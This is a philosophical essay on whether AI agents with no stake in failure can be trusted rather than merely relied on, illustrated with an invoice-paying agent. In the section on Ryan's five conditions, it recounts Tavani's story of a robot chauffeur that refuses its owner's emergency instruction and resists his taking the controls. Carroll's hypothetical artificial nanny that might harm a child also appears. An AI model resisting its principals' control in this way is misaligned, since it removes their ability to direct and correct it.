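# Can Machines That Have No Sense of Risk Be Trusted?

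## What trust is, and why it matters what the trusted party can lose

Trust is the attitude people take when they leave something they care about with someone else and do not guard it. They trust employees with money, doctors with their bodies and strangers with directions. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), an early and still influential paper, Annette Baier complained of a "strange silence" about trust in moral philosophy, although psychologists, sociologists and lawyers had already studied it. Nearly all the work since has been about trust between people, who usually have something to lose when they let others down. Software that acts on someone's behalf seems to have nothing to lose, so philosophers, engineers and lawyers disagree about whether anyone can trust it or only rely on it.

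Suppose a joinery firm with eight employees gets about two hundred invoices a month from timber merchants, hauliers and its landlord. The owner has been paying them herself on Sunday evenings and wants to stop. She can hire a part-time bookkeeper or subscribe to an AI agent. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending payments or editing files, as well as producing text. This one would read each invoice, match it to an order and pay it from the firm's account.

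Suppose an email then arrives that looks as if it came from the timber merchant, with new bank details, and £20,000 goes to a fraudster. If the bookkeeper sent the money, he may lose his job, and other firms in the town will hear about it and may not hire him. If he was in on the fraud, he faces prosecution. If he was merely careless, he will probably feel wretched. If the agent sent the money, none of this happens to the agent. The owner can cancel the subscription, but then the company selling it loses a customer, and the agent itself loses nothing. The software has no wages, career or liberty to lose, and on ordinary assumptions it has no conscience either.

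In both cases the firm has lost £20,000, and the real timber merchant is still waiting for payment. What the truster, the one who trusts, stands to lose is the exposure. What the trustee, the one who is trusted, stands to lose by failing is the stake. When philosophers connect trust with risk, they mostly mean exposure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, for instance, makes the truster's vulnerability a condition of trust, since nobody needs to trust where a guarantee exists. The stake need not grow with the exposure. A misdirected payment of £200,000 would cost the firm ten times as much as one of £20,000, but the bookkeeper could lose only the same job in either case.

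### Three meanings of "a sense of risk"

The complaint that machines have no sense of risk combines abilities and circumstances that can occur separately, as the invoice example shows.

Estimating risk means representing how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. The agent might be very good at this without its estimates affecting what it does. It might estimate a 7 per cent probability that the timber invoice is fraudulent and a possible loss of £20,000, and still pay on the due date because its instructions are to pay every matched invoice then.

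Responding to risk means acting differently as the likelihood or severity of failure changes. Software can do this with a crude rule, such as holding any payment above £5,000 until the owner approves it. It would then hold payment on a £20,000 invoice but not on an £80 one, even though it doesn't represent probabilities and loses nothing if a payment goes wrong.

A person can have a stake without having either of these abilities. Suppose the bookkeeper is in his first week and at the end of a long day. He would lose his job over a mistake of this size, but he does not notice the new account number, and he sends the £20,000 exactly as he sent £80 for drill bits an hour before.

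A good bookkeeper has all of these traits, and the familiar explanation is that each leads to the next. He has something to lose, so he looks out for what might go wrong, so he rings the timber merchant before he pays. Presumably that is why everyday speech uses one phrase for all of them. But the explanation is shaky even for people, because fear of loss can also make them act badly. *(Un)trustworthiness and (In)competence* (Hawley, 2015) describes a "clean-hands" vice of over-caution, in which people hedge every promise and avoid every responsibility so that nobody can ever catch them out. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) mentions physicians who prescribe antibiotics for a common cold because they are afraid of breaching their patients' trust. A bookkeeper in this frame of mind would hold every invoice for a second look, and the firm's suppliers would stop delivering.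 A stake gives someone a useful motive to be careful, but it does not ensure that the care goes where the employer needs it.

### Reliance, and the evidence that trust is something more

To rely on a person or thing is to act on the expectation that it will perform, whatever the reason it performs. People rely in this way on alarm clocks and bridges as well as on each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Richard Holton holds that someone who relies on an event only has to plan around its happening, and may doubt that it will. Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance "plus some extra factor", but they disagree about what that factor is. The phrase is Katherine Hawley's, and Durán and Pozzi use it to frame their survey.

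The main evidence that trust differs from reliance is how people react when things go wrong. Baier writes that those who trust "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Hawley (2016), in *Trust, Distrust, and Epistemic Injustice*, compares a friend who fails to turn up for coffee with coffee that fails to keep her awake. She may resent the friend and feel that the friend owes her an apology, but it would be confused to resent the coffee. People can also rely on a person without trusting them. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, imagines a burglar who relies completely on a homeowner to leave at nine every Monday, as she has for a month. If she stays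 in with a cold, she has not betrayed him.

Feeling betrayed is an imperfect sign of trust. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while half expecting him to abuse the favour, hoping that being trusted will make him more responsible. If he does abuse it, "betrayal" seems too strong a word. A trustee can also fail by accident, and then it would be a mistake to feel betrayed. The contrast between betrayal and disappointment is still good evidence that ordinary trust involves more than reliance, but it doesn't show what would justify feeling betrayed.

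Most of the disputants agree on two conditions for trust, the first being that the trustee is competent. Hawley points out that a nice person who cannot say no, takes on too much and misses deadlines is also untrustworthy, and that this failing is probably more common than dishonesty. Even a kind bookkeeper with everything to lose should not be trusted with tax returns he does not understand.

The truster also has to leave the trustee some discretion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that, past a certain point, the more one monitors and constrains people, the less one trusts them. If the owner rereads all two hundred invoices before releasing the money, she is relying on the bookkeeper only for his typing. Rereading them may still be worthwhile, depending on how often errors happen and what they cost. The trustee, in turn, must recognise the limits of his discretion without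 being given a list. Baier gives the example of a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. He means well, but he is untrustworthy as a babysitter because he has gone beyond what he was trusted to do.

### Trust as a prediction

On the simplest account, to trust people is only to judge it likely enough that they will perform, and to act on that judgement. This approach fits economics, where Furlong, in *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought*, describes trust as part of a "purely calculative" theory of behaviour, in which people attach subjective probabilities to what others will do.

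The sociologist James Coleman, in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), gave the standard formula. Let p be the probability that the trustee comes through, G what the truster gains if that happens, and L what the truster loses if it does not. Placing trust is worth it when the expected gain, p × G, is larger than the expected loss, (1 − p) × L. Rearranged, the condition is

p / (1 − p) > L / G

or, in words, the odds of performance must exceed the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain.

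Suppose handing over the invoices is worth £500 a month to the owner, after she has paid for the help, and the failure she worries about would cost £20,000. The loss is 40 times the gain, so she should hand the work over only if the odds of a month without such a failure are better than 40 to 1, a probability above about 97.6 per cent. If a bookkeeper avoids the failure in 99 months out of 100, the odds are 99 to 1 and the owner should go ahead, because the expected gain is £495 and the expected loss is £200. At 97 months out of 100, the odds are only about 32 to 1. The expected gain is then £485 and the expected loss £600, so she should keep paying the bills herself, even though 97 per cent sounds dependable.

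She can also lower the other side of the inequality by having the bank cap what can leave the account. If the worst month then costs £2,000, the ratio drops to 4 and any probability above 80 per cent is high enough.

G and L are the truster's gain and loss, and the formula has no term for the trustee's stake. That stake can still matter a great deal because it may change p. Perhaps the bookkeeper is 97 per cent reliable when nobody would ever find out, and 99 per cent reliable when his job depends on it. But a trustee that was 99 per cent reliable for some other reason would pass the same test, so Coleman's condition does not require the trustee to have interests.

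It also does not require the trustee to have morals. According to *Altruismus, Moralität und Vertrauen*, a 1992 article in the journal *Analyse & Kritik*, Coleman's approach shows that an egoist without a conscience may place trust in another such egoist, provided strategic considerations play no part in the decision. The article adds that once they do, trust between such people is generally hard to establish. For example, a bookkeeper who cares only about himself will steal if he can gain more by stealing than by staying honest. The owner can work this out beforehand and will not hire him. When the trustee is strategic, p depends on what he wants and what he stands to lose, so the truster cannot simply look it up as he could the failure rate of a printer.

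The usual objection to the predictive account is that it describes reliance rather than trust. For example, the burglar watching the house could use Coleman's formula unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports this criticism of what it calls risk-assessment views, and *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) bases an argument about machines on it. A defender can reply that someone deciding whether to hand over the invoices needs a prediction, and that the rest is sentiment. The other accounts of trust are attempts to show that the rest is more than sentiment.

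### Whose interests, and whose good will

The political scientist Russell Hardin, in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), also treats trust as a prediction, but he requires it to rest on what he calls encapsulated interest. In a passage quoted in the entry for trust by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, he explains that the trustee values the continuing relationship with the truster and so has a reason of his own to take the truster's interests into account. The truster's interests thus become part of his own. In this sense, the owner of the joinery firm trusts her bookkeeper if she thinks he will look after her money because he wants to go on working for her. Expecting the right behaviour is not enough, since Hardin requires, in another passage that Hatherley quotes, that the trustee take the truster's interests into account "because they are mine".

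The trustee's stake matters most on Hardin's account, which requires the trustee to have an interest in a relationship that failure would damage. A bookkeeper who retires on Friday and is moving abroad has almost no interest left in keeping the owner's custom, so Hardin's account gives the owner almost no reason to trust him with Friday's payments. Many people would say that they could trust him perfectly well if he is a decent man.

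The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He values the relationship and serves most of their interests in order to preserve it, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew why. He is a hard case for Hardin because he meets the terms of Hardin's account yet is merely reliable. According to Farrell's *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, Laurence Becker goes further and holds that trust of Hardin's kind cannot ultimately be distinguished from knowledge and power, though Farrell thinks Becker over-simplifies considerably.

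On Baier's view, it misses good will. Trust for her is reliance on other people's good will toward us, as opposed to their habits, their fears or motives that have nothing to do with us. She considers a shop where someone has poisoned the food on the shelves. Customers may have no choice but to keep buying there. They can rely on the new security guards to frighten poisoners off, and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits to make him take precautions, without trusting anyone. They may also trust the shopkeeper, if they think he would rather not see his customers harmed. Trust is often mixed with these other kinds of reliance. Her first definition of trust is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", to which she adds the lack of good will.

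Baier's examples cast doubt on the everyday idea that people trust those who have something to lose. If the £20,000 disappears, the bookkeeper stands to lose his job and his reputation, and he fears the courts. These are good reasons to rely on him but, like the security guards and the profits in the earlier examples, they are not by themselves reasons to trust him. Guilt is different because a person who feels guilty about the firm's loss very likely wished the firm well to begin with, so his capacity for guilt is a sign of the goodwill Baier is looking for. Her account requires a trustee that can care about someone, and therefore has concerns of its own, but not one that will suffer for failing.

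The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several objections to explaining trust in terms of good will. People seem to trust strangers without presuming any good will in them, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting the victim. Karen Jones, who once defended a version of Baier's view, tried to repair it by adding that the trustee must be moved by the thought that someone is counting on him, but she later gave up the approach. Defining good will as friendly feeling excludes too many trustworthy people, but if the definition includes conscientiousness and every other decent motive, having good will means only having some positive motive.

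### Trust without a required motive

One way out is to define trust without reference to the trustee's motives. Margaret Urban Walker distinguishes trust from reliance by the kind of expectation the truster has. People who merely rely on someone predict what he will do, while people who trust him also think he *ought* to do it and hold him responsible if he does not. He may have many kinds of reasons for doing it, and Walker's list includes "fear of penalties for poor performance". On this view, the bookkeeper who checks account numbers because he dreads dismissal can be trustworthy after all.

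Hawley argues that it is fair to expect something of people in this way only if they have a commitment to do it. To trust people to do something is to believe that they are committed to doing it and to rely on them to follow through. The commitment may be explicit, like a promise, or may come with a role, and it may even be unwelcome. If Hawley counts on a colleague to remind her of a meeting and the colleague does not, the fault is Hawley's, because the colleague never took that on. The bookkeeper, by contrast, made a commitment to pay the right people by taking the job.

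Hawley arrived at this partly by asking what distrust is, which good-will accounts explain badly. If trust is reliance on good will, distrust should involve expecting ill will. But the owner might distrust a bookkeeper because he is careless, without thinking he wishes her harm. On Hawley's account, she believes he is committed to getting the payments right but won't rely on him to do it, which seems correct.

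The account has counterexamples. Andrew Kirton takes one from a sailor whose ship had sunk. The officers were fairly safe in lifeboats while the enlisted men struggled in the water, and the sailor trusted the navy rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first. They followed it, and he felt betrayed. If he did trust them, he trusted them to *break* a commitment. The account also has a practical weakness that bears on the invoices. A commitment that someone never acknowledged, or never wanted, does little to help the truster predict whether he will honour it.

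Hawley's definition does not mention interests. For her, trustworthy people act in line with their commitments "regardless of motive". The trustee must therefore be able to have commitments, but the definition does not require that the trustee lose anything by breaking them. It also leaves open whether something with no interests at all could have commitments.

On Hawley's account, one must also ask whether either trust or distrust is appropriate before choosing between them. The University of St Andrews, where she taught, illustrates this with a table. Nobody relies on a table to tell the time, but it would be strange to say that anyone distrusts it, because a table is the wrong sort of thing to trust or distrust. A person can also be the right sort of trustee for one purpose and the wrong sort for another. Hawley might rely on noisy teenagers in a café to keep her awake, but they have no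 obligation to do so and she could not reasonably resent them for going quiet. People can make mistakes in both directions. It is presumptuous to treat a neighbour's taste in jackets as a matter of trust, and insulting to rely on a friend's promise only as one relies on a weather forecast. It makes sense to ask whether the bookkeeper deserves trust only once he has accepted the job.

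## The view that machines can be relied on but not trusted

Several philosophers hold that calling an AI system trustworthy is a category mistake, which means applying a description to something it could not possibly fit, as when someone asks what colour Tuesday is. On this view, the software that pays the joinery firm's invoices is, like a table, the wrong sort of thing to trust or distrust. The owner may still rely on it as heavily as its record warrants. If it sends £20,000 to a fraudster, she may be disappointed, but it has not betrayed her, because she never trusted it.

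The dispute sharpened in 2019, when the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) recount in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that the group wanted AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, and called trustworthiness "a prerequisite" for developing and using it. According to Ryan, the group admitted that people do not usually call machines trustworthy, but proposed to apply the word to AI technology as well as to the organisations that build and use it. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, rejected the phrase "trustworthy AI". Everett and colleagues quote the objection that trust in AI is "conceptual nonsense".

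### Ryan's five conditions

Ryan gives the fullest argument for the charge. He collects what the main accounts of trust have in common, adds the points on which they differ, and arrives at five conditions for saying that A trusts B to do X:

1. A is confident that B will do X.
2. A believes that B is competent to do X.
3. A is vulnerable to what B does.
4. A may feel betrayed if B does not do X.
5. A thinks that B has the right sort of motive for doing X.

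The predictive account, which Ryan calls the rational account, requires only the first three of the five. Accounts based on good will, such as Baier's, and normative accounts, such as Walker's, require all five but differ about the right motive.

Ryan thinks AI can meet the first three conditions. He illustrates confidence and competence with a friend who promises to climb Everest with him. Ryan has no confidence in the friend if he always drops his grand plans, while a friend who is sincere but unfit lacks the competence. AI systems may fall short in either way, but Ryan regards that as an engineering problem and points out that chess programs were once weak. Vulnerability is easy to establish, since a passenger in a self-driving car is exposed to what the car does.

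Machines first fail at the fourth condition. Ryan borrows a story from the philosopher Herman Tavani, who imagines owning a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot. Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital, so he tells the robot to run a red light. It refuses, because its job is to protect the passengers, and it resists when he tries to take the controls. Tavani says he felt let down, but he concedes that it would be unfair to say the robot betrayed him, since its programming left it no freedom to do otherwise. Ryan concludes that Tavani had misplaced his trust.

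On the fifth condition, Ryan argues that machines cannot have good will because nothing matters to them. A trustee with good will is moved by the thought that someone is counting on it. Engineers can make a system imitate concern, but Ryan holds that a system without feelings cannot be moved. He thinks AI also fails the normative account of trust, because it can be neither blamed nor held responsible. On that account, if a friend's secret is that he has a kidnapped politician in his basement, someone asked to keep it must be able to see that this is a good reason to break trust. A trustee must also be a fit target for blame if he breaks trust without a good reason.

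The remaining account is the predictive one, and AI fully meets its conditions. Ryan argues that this account describes reliance rather than trust. His main example, taken from the philosopher Nancy Potter, is a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well because he fears legal sanctions. Like the employer who keeps women on his staff to daydream about, he is reliable but not trustworthy. Women who know his motive can be disappointed in him but not betrayed by him. If trust depended only on his record, they could trust him, and Ryan takes this to be a good reason for rejecting the predictive account.

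The employer behaves well only because he has a great deal to lose, and for that reason Ryan denies that his good behaviour earns trust. This objection to trusting machines therefore differs from the common complaint that they have nothing to lose. If someone found a way to fine the invoice agent, and the fines made it more careful, Ryan would presumably put it in the same class as the employer.

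The example also causes trouble for one of the accounts Ryan relies on. Walker's list of acceptable motives includes fear of penalties, so on her view the women could trust the employer if they think he ought to treat them decently and hold him to it. If he harassed one of them, they would surely resent it and not just be disappointed, whether or not they had ever trusted him, because he is a person who had a duty not to do it. Resentment is therefore a better sign that they were dealing with a responsible agent than that they had trusted one. The employer and the invoice agent both lack good will, but they still differ because the invoice agent also lacks responsibility.

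Ryan confined his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and described their reactions as programmed in advance. This does not describe current AI agents well, because they learn most of their behaviour in training and do many kinds of work. His argument still applies to them to the extent that it rests on the absence of feeling and responsibility, since greater capability does not by itself supply either.

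### What patients might lose

Hatherley argues that the difference between trust and reliance has practical consequences in medicine. His example is Brendan, who has a chronic illness and has seen the same doctor for 15 years. When his pain gets worse, he makes an appointment, confident that she will help. A burglar can rely on a homeowner's routine without trusting the homeowner, but Brendan both relies on his doctor and trusts her. Patients who trust their doctors are more willing to seek care, disclose embarrassing facts and keep to a treatment.

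When a doctor uses a stethoscope, the patient relies on the instrument but still trusts the doctor, who interprets what she hears. Hatherley worries about systems that diagnose better than doctors do. A doctor who knows that a system is more accurate than she is ought to defer to it, and then the judgement that decides Brendan's treatment comes from something with no motives. Hatherley cites Hardin, who wrote that he would not "in our usual sense, trust a fully programmed automaton", even one designed to serve his interests, though he might rely on it heavily. If the system misses a tumour and the patient dies, people will blame its designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital. Hatherley compares trust in such a system to trusting the sun to rise.

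Hatherley is right that patients may lose something, but how much they lose depends on what the doctor still does. She may choose the system, decide when its answer does not fit the patient, and explain the result. Brendan can trust her to do all that. Hatherley also sets aside trust in hospitals and the medical profession, which might make up for some of the loss. A patient could also reasonably accept a weaker relationship with the doctor in exchange for fewer missed tumours.

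### Whether a machine can know that someone trusts it

Ryan and Hatherley mostly assume that machines lack the inner life that trust requires. In *Some Circumstances Under Which It Is Rational … Not to Trust Artificial Agents*, Buechner (2025) tries to specify what is missing. He first considers trust as only expectation based on a track record. People can trust machines in this sense, but he thinks it misses what people mean by trust. If trust also involves responsibility, the trustee must understand what being responsible means in its own case, and that seems to require a mind.

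Buechner claims that no artificial agent can have this understanding, because none can have a self or take a first-person point of view. His argument depends on the difference between knowing a fact about someone and knowing that you are that person. Suppose the firm's bookkeeper loses his memory and finds a note that reads "The bookkeeper at the joinery firm must check every new account number". He understands the note and may even agree that the bookkeeper should do the check, but he will not ring the timber merchant himself until he realises that *he* is the bookkeeper.

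According to Buechner, an artificial agent is permanently in this position. Let D be a complete description that fits only that agent. The agent can know that D has the job of paying the invoices and that the owner trusts D, but it cannot know that it is D. Giving it the equation "me = D" does not help, because it would already have to understand "me" to use the equation. So it cannot know that anyone trusts it or that it is responsible for anything.

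One objection is that software handles such cases every day. If the instructions tell an agent that it is Agent 7, and a rule requires Agent 7 to hold payments above £5,000, the agent holds them, unlike the bookkeeper with amnesia. Buechner can reply that using the word "I" correctly is different from understanding it, because he thinks understanding it requires direct acquaintance with one's own self. But then the missing understanding doesn't affect how the agent handles the invoices, so the argument doesn't show that the agent will perform badly.

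Buechner's main premise is also a very strong claim. He defers the full argument that machines cannot have selves to a forthcoming book, and in the same article he says that the question of whether digital agents can be conscious cannot currently be resolved. If so, the claim that machines cannot know that people trust them is uncertain too.

Buechner doesn't conclude that trust in machines is always a mistake, either. He and Tavani had earlier built a model of trust for digital settings, drawing on Walker's idea that people trust whole places and institutions by default, without picking out individuals. An artificial agent can enter such a relationship as a surrogate for a human who would otherwise fill the role, and it is rational to withhold trust when the agent is not a suitable surrogate. Ryan had already rejected an earlier version of this idea, which used eBay as its example. He argued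 that bidders rely on the website and its algorithms but trust the company and the people who work there.

Buechner's view of penalties is closer to the everyday view than Ryan's is. He thinks there should be moral, legal or reputational penalties for breaking trust, because otherwise trust would be an empty agreement. But he leaves legal and moral penalties out of his definition of trust because, he argues, nobody could specify what they punish without first knowing what trust is.

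### Keeping machines merely reliable

If machines cannot be trusted because they lack good will, engineers might one day supply it. According to *Trustworthy AI*, a set of replies to commentators, the philosopher Song holds that current AI can only be reliable but that future AI with the right kind of agency and good will might be trustworthy. This weakens the charge that trusting a machine is a category mistake, because further research could not make a category mistake correct.

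In *Artificial Goodwill and Human Vulnerability*, Carroll (2025) also treats trustworthy AI as possible, but argues that nobody should build it. The consultancy OwnYourAI summarizes the article in *Enterprise AI Analysis*, which lists three things that good will might mean in a machine, none of them true of present systems. The machine might be capable of ill will but not act on it, have friendly feelings, or treat the fact that someone is counting on it as a compelling reason to act.

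Carroll gives the example of an artificial nanny. A nanny with real good will is disposed to care for the child, but dispositions sometimes fail to show themselves, so it might wake up one morning hating people. If it then harmed the child, it would have betrayed the family. A merely reliable nanny could also harm the child, but only by malfunctioning, as a bookshelf might collapse. Since people can choose which kind to build, Carroll thinks they should avoid the added risk of betrayal.

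The argument depends on a comparison of failure rates that nobody can yet make. Suppose the merely reliable nanny fails seriously on one day in 1,000, and the one with good will on one day in 10,000, because it copes better with situations its makers did not foresee. Even if parents consider a betrayal three times as bad as a malfunction, the expected harm from the nanny with good will is less than a third of that from the other. Parents who hire a human nanny already accept the risk of betrayal, partly because they want someone who will use her judgement. Carroll has a good case only if good will would improve performance little or not at all.

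### If prediction is a kind of trust

Ryan admits that AI meets every condition of the predictive account. If that account describes a real kind of trust, his conclusion that AI cannot be trusted does not follow. His argument therefore depends on his reasons for calling what the account describes reliance rather than trust.

One of those reasons, taken from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, is that people sometimes trust those with poor records, as when governments grant amnesties or sign treaties with former enemies. But Coleman's formula allows for this. If there is a 40 per cent chance that rebels will honour a ceasefire, the odds are 2 to 3, and trusting them is worthwhile whenever the possible gain is more than one and a half times the possible loss. Ending a war may well be worth that much. O'Neill also observes that competent people with the same evidence should agree about who is reliable,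 yet may differ about whom to trust. A defender of prediction would expect that too, because two business owners who both think a bookkeeper is 97 per cent likely to be reliable can have different sums at risk.

The sexist employer is harder to explain away, but predictions can draw on more than his past good behaviour. Women who know that only the law restrains him can predict that he will behave worse wherever he thinks it won't reach him, such as on a business trip, and they have good reason not to count on him there. This explains much of the unease, but not their judgement of his character, since they would think badly of him even if the law were certain to reach him everywhere. The example shows that calling a *person* trustworthy often praises his motives, but not that every use of "trust" must do so.

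Buechner describes a similar case in which Jack has always done a certain task when Jill asked. If his record is all she knows, Buechner says, she should not trust him to do it again, because he may have done it only when he felt like it. But this is a reason to doubt the prediction that he will do it again, and it applies to the invoice agent as well. The owner can learn little from ninety-nine good months about a kind of fraud that never came up in them, and she needs to know something about why the agent gets things right before she assumes its record will hold in new conditions.

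Ordinary speech does not support the claim that trusting a machine is a category mistake. People talk of trusting Google Maps, or of not trusting a phone battery to last through a run, as Viehoff (2023) observes. This is not simply careless usage, since participants in a study that Everett and colleagues describe thought it made sense to speak of trusting an AI, but not of trusting the moon or the number five. The philosopher Alberto Giubilini suspects that such talk either treats machines as if they were human or changes the meaning of the word. He uses an example of Holton's, in which a climber can grab a rope or take a companion's hand. The climber can use physics to work out whether the rope will hold and whether his companion is strong enough, but not whether she will make the effort, so he has to trust her to do that. This may explain why people trust each other in a way they do not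 trust ropes. It is less convincing as an account of the phone battery, because hardly anyone thinks of a battery as human.

Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* that if we replace the narrow meaning of trust with a purely predictive one, we can hardly separate trustworthy AI from merely reliable AI, so the word "trustworthy" would add nothing. Some philosophers look for a middle way in accounts that allow trust in objects, such as those that define trust as relying on something without continuing to check it. Ryan and Hatherley do establish that present AI gives people no good reason for the kind of trust that expects good will or responsibility. The owner of the joinery firm would be wrong to count on the agent to look out for the business out of care for her.

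### Whether the word does harm

Someone could think that people can trust machines in a thin sense and still want officials and companies to stop saying so. Ryan's practical complaint is that when a firm calls its system trustworthy, customers may blame the system for failures when they should blame the firm. Lewis, Marsh and Pitt make the same accusation more bluntly, writing that those who market AI as trustworthy also claim that it is "beyond the control" of its creators once it leaves the shop floor.

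Their own comparison suggests that the word "autonomous" may obscure responsibility more than "trustworthy" does. They say that "autonomous" in "lethal autonomous weapons" allows the military to be evasive about who is responsible for the effects. A company that wants to avoid blame for the missing £20,000 would gain more by claiming that its agent acted independently than by claiming that it was trustworthy, which sounds rather like a warranty. The European guidelines that popularised the phrase also called for mechanisms to ensure responsibility and accountability for AI systems, as Ryan notes. He adds that makers of self-driving cars were accepting responsibility for their vehicles at the time, though he suspects they would have passed it on to the software if they could.

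The other practical objection is that talk of trust encourages people to make themselves vulnerable. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, an article from 2026, treats "trust in AI" as a metaphor and recommends talking about reliability instead, because the metaphor may lead people to think tools have feelings or morals. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, also from 2026, describes clinical chatbots whose simulated attentiveness can strike patients as more empathic than a doctor's. The danger to those patients is real, but it comes from how the chatbot talks to them, and calling it "reliable AI" in a policy document would not change that.

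What people say about trust is a poor guide to how far they expose themselves to risk. Everett and colleagues report a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their own judgements by similar amounts after hearing from either. Other studies have found people who say they trust a system but do not use it. If people can rely on a system more or less than their stated trust suggests, replacing the word "trust" with "reliance" might do little to change their behaviour.

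Researchers could easily test whether the word "trustworthy" itself does harm. They could describe the same invoice agent to some business owners as trustworthy and to others as reliable, count how many payments each group checked, and ask whom they blamed when money went missing. Neither Ryan nor Hatherley cites such a comparison, and without one the harm is only a reasonable suspicion. Owners might stop checking the agent just as quickly if they were told it was reliable.

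## The view that an agent with nothing to lose cannot be trusted with judgement

People with no settled view of what "trust" means may still object to letting software decide where £20,000 goes, because the software loses nothing if it decides badly. Illingworth (2026) gives the popular version of this objection in *AI Agents Do Not Play Games. You Do*, which is that an employee has a mortgage, a career, a reputation and a conscience, and an AI agent has none of them. In one of his examples, researchers at Stanford told a negotiating agent to buy an iPhone for $500, and it agreed to pay $900, an overpayment that would cost the buyer $400 and the agent nothing.

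Ryan would not call the joinery firm's invoice agent trustworthy even if fines made it careful. But giving the agent something to lose could in principle resolve Illingworth's complaint, so how strong that complaint is depends on what having something to lose contributes to good decisions.

### Caring as part of judgement

Others in this debate often quote the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that computers "don't give a damn". In a 2006 interview with Costas Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, he used science to explain what he meant by giving a damn. Scientists hold theories that rule out some possible results, then run experiments that could produce those results. If a result conflicts with the theory, someone who did not care "couldn't possibly be a scientist". Caring usually means looking for a faulty instrument or a bad calculation, but occasionally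 it means admitting that the whole theory is wrong and giving it up.

A bookkeeper does the same thing on a small scale. The order book shows that the firm owes the timber merchant £20,000, the email gives a new bank account, and the merchant has used the same bank for years. On Haugeland's view, the bookkeeper has to be bothered by how badly these facts fit together until he has sorted it out, and just noticing it isn't enough. If he cares in this way, he has a stake even if nobody would sack him, because he loses something he wants when the wrong person gets the money.

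Haugeland also thought that people can distinguish what they are told to do from what they ought to do, while a computer cannot refuse its highest-priority program. One reply is that a person who refuses an order out of conscience is only obeying a higher-priority rule of his own. Haugeland called that idea "absurd, and even vile", but that is not an argument against it. AI models now decline some instructions because their developers trained them to. He would presumably have said that this training is just another instruction, but parents and teachers train people too, and he does not explain in the interview why the results are so different.

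In *On the Internet* (2001), Haugeland's teacher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people become skilled only by taking risks that matter to them. Beginners follow rules, and can blame the rules when things go wrong. With experience they notice more about each situation than any rule covers, and must choose a plan without knowing whether it will work. A driver who leaves the motorway too fast, for example, must decide whether to ease off the accelerator or brake. He is relieved if he gets round the bend and shaken if he starts to skid. Dreyfus thought learners need these feelings, and cited Patricia Benner's research on nurses. She found that trainees who did not accept both the joy of a job well done and the remorse of mistakes stopped improving, and eventually burned out trying to keep track of all the rules.

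Dreyfus's evidence is about how people learn. One of his examples is chess, where a competent player feels her mistakes "in the pit of the stomach". Chess programs have no such feelings and have long beaten the best human players. So strong feelings may be how people acquire expertise without being part of expertise itself.

The second edition of Dreyfus's book contains another awkward case for his view. When he finished the manuscript in 1999, he expected web search to stay poor, because a computer without a body or interests could not judge what was relevant to people who had both. Google then proved him wrong, as he acknowledged. Its PageRank method treated each link to a page as a vote and gave more weight to votes from important pages. The program understood none of the pages, but it worked because it could count links made by people who had cared about what they were linking to.

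Language models borrow human concern on a much larger scale. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that they are "handed the world on a silver platter" in human writing. An invoice agent built on such a model can learn what worried bookkeepers look for without being worried itself. This doesn't work for problems that people have left no record of, such as a type of fraud no one has yet described.

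Mitchell was writing in memory of the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who turned Haugeland's remark into a theory of what machines should and should not do. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, Smith separates reckoning, the calculation at which computers excel, from judgement, which he defines as deliberation "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". A system capable of judgement must be able to tell right answers from wrong ones and care about the difference. Smith wrote of existing computers, in a passage Mitchell quotes, "Nothing matters to them." He was terrified that people would use reckoning where judgement is required, and that they would be so impressed by reckoning that they would come to expect only that from each other.

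It is often hard to tell whether a machine's mistake comes from not caring or from not knowing. Elliott Hauser's review of Smith's book, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, mentions that an early rule-based system might suggest boiling a patient's infected kidney, which would cure the infection and kill the patient. A current chatbot would not suggest this, and hardly anyone thinks that is because it cares more about patients. Smith argued that driving safely in a city requires judgement. Paul Taylor, in the London Review of Books' *Insanely Complicated, Hopelessly Inadequate*, answers that careful engineering might make a car safe enough "even if it doesn't really know what it is doing". Crash records are better evidence for settling that disagreement than a theory of judgement.

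Hauser wishes Smith had said more about people who lack judgement, since racism and sexism existed in people long before anyone found them in algorithms. Smith's remedy is to keep human judgement involved wherever people use reckoning systems, but that depends on how good the person's judgement is. A bookkeeper approving his 150th invoice of the month may also be reckoning, and doing it badly.

Smith is more convincing about where the danger lies. Paying invoices is nearly all reckoning, until an email arrives that calls for judgement. The owner can't pick out in advance which of the two hundred invoices need judgement, because spotting them is most of the job.

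### What guilt and punishment do

Another version of the argument shifts the emphasis from the individual's mind to the people around him. *Is hallucination really why AI cannot be trusted?* (2026), an essay on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, starts from the fact that people trust each other without being able to see into each other's minds. It offers the hypothesis that they can do so because groups correct their members. Someone who breaks a promise feels guilty, and other people become uneasy, remember it and tell others. Humans evolved in conditions where each person's survival depended on others, which probably explains why harming others came to feel painful.

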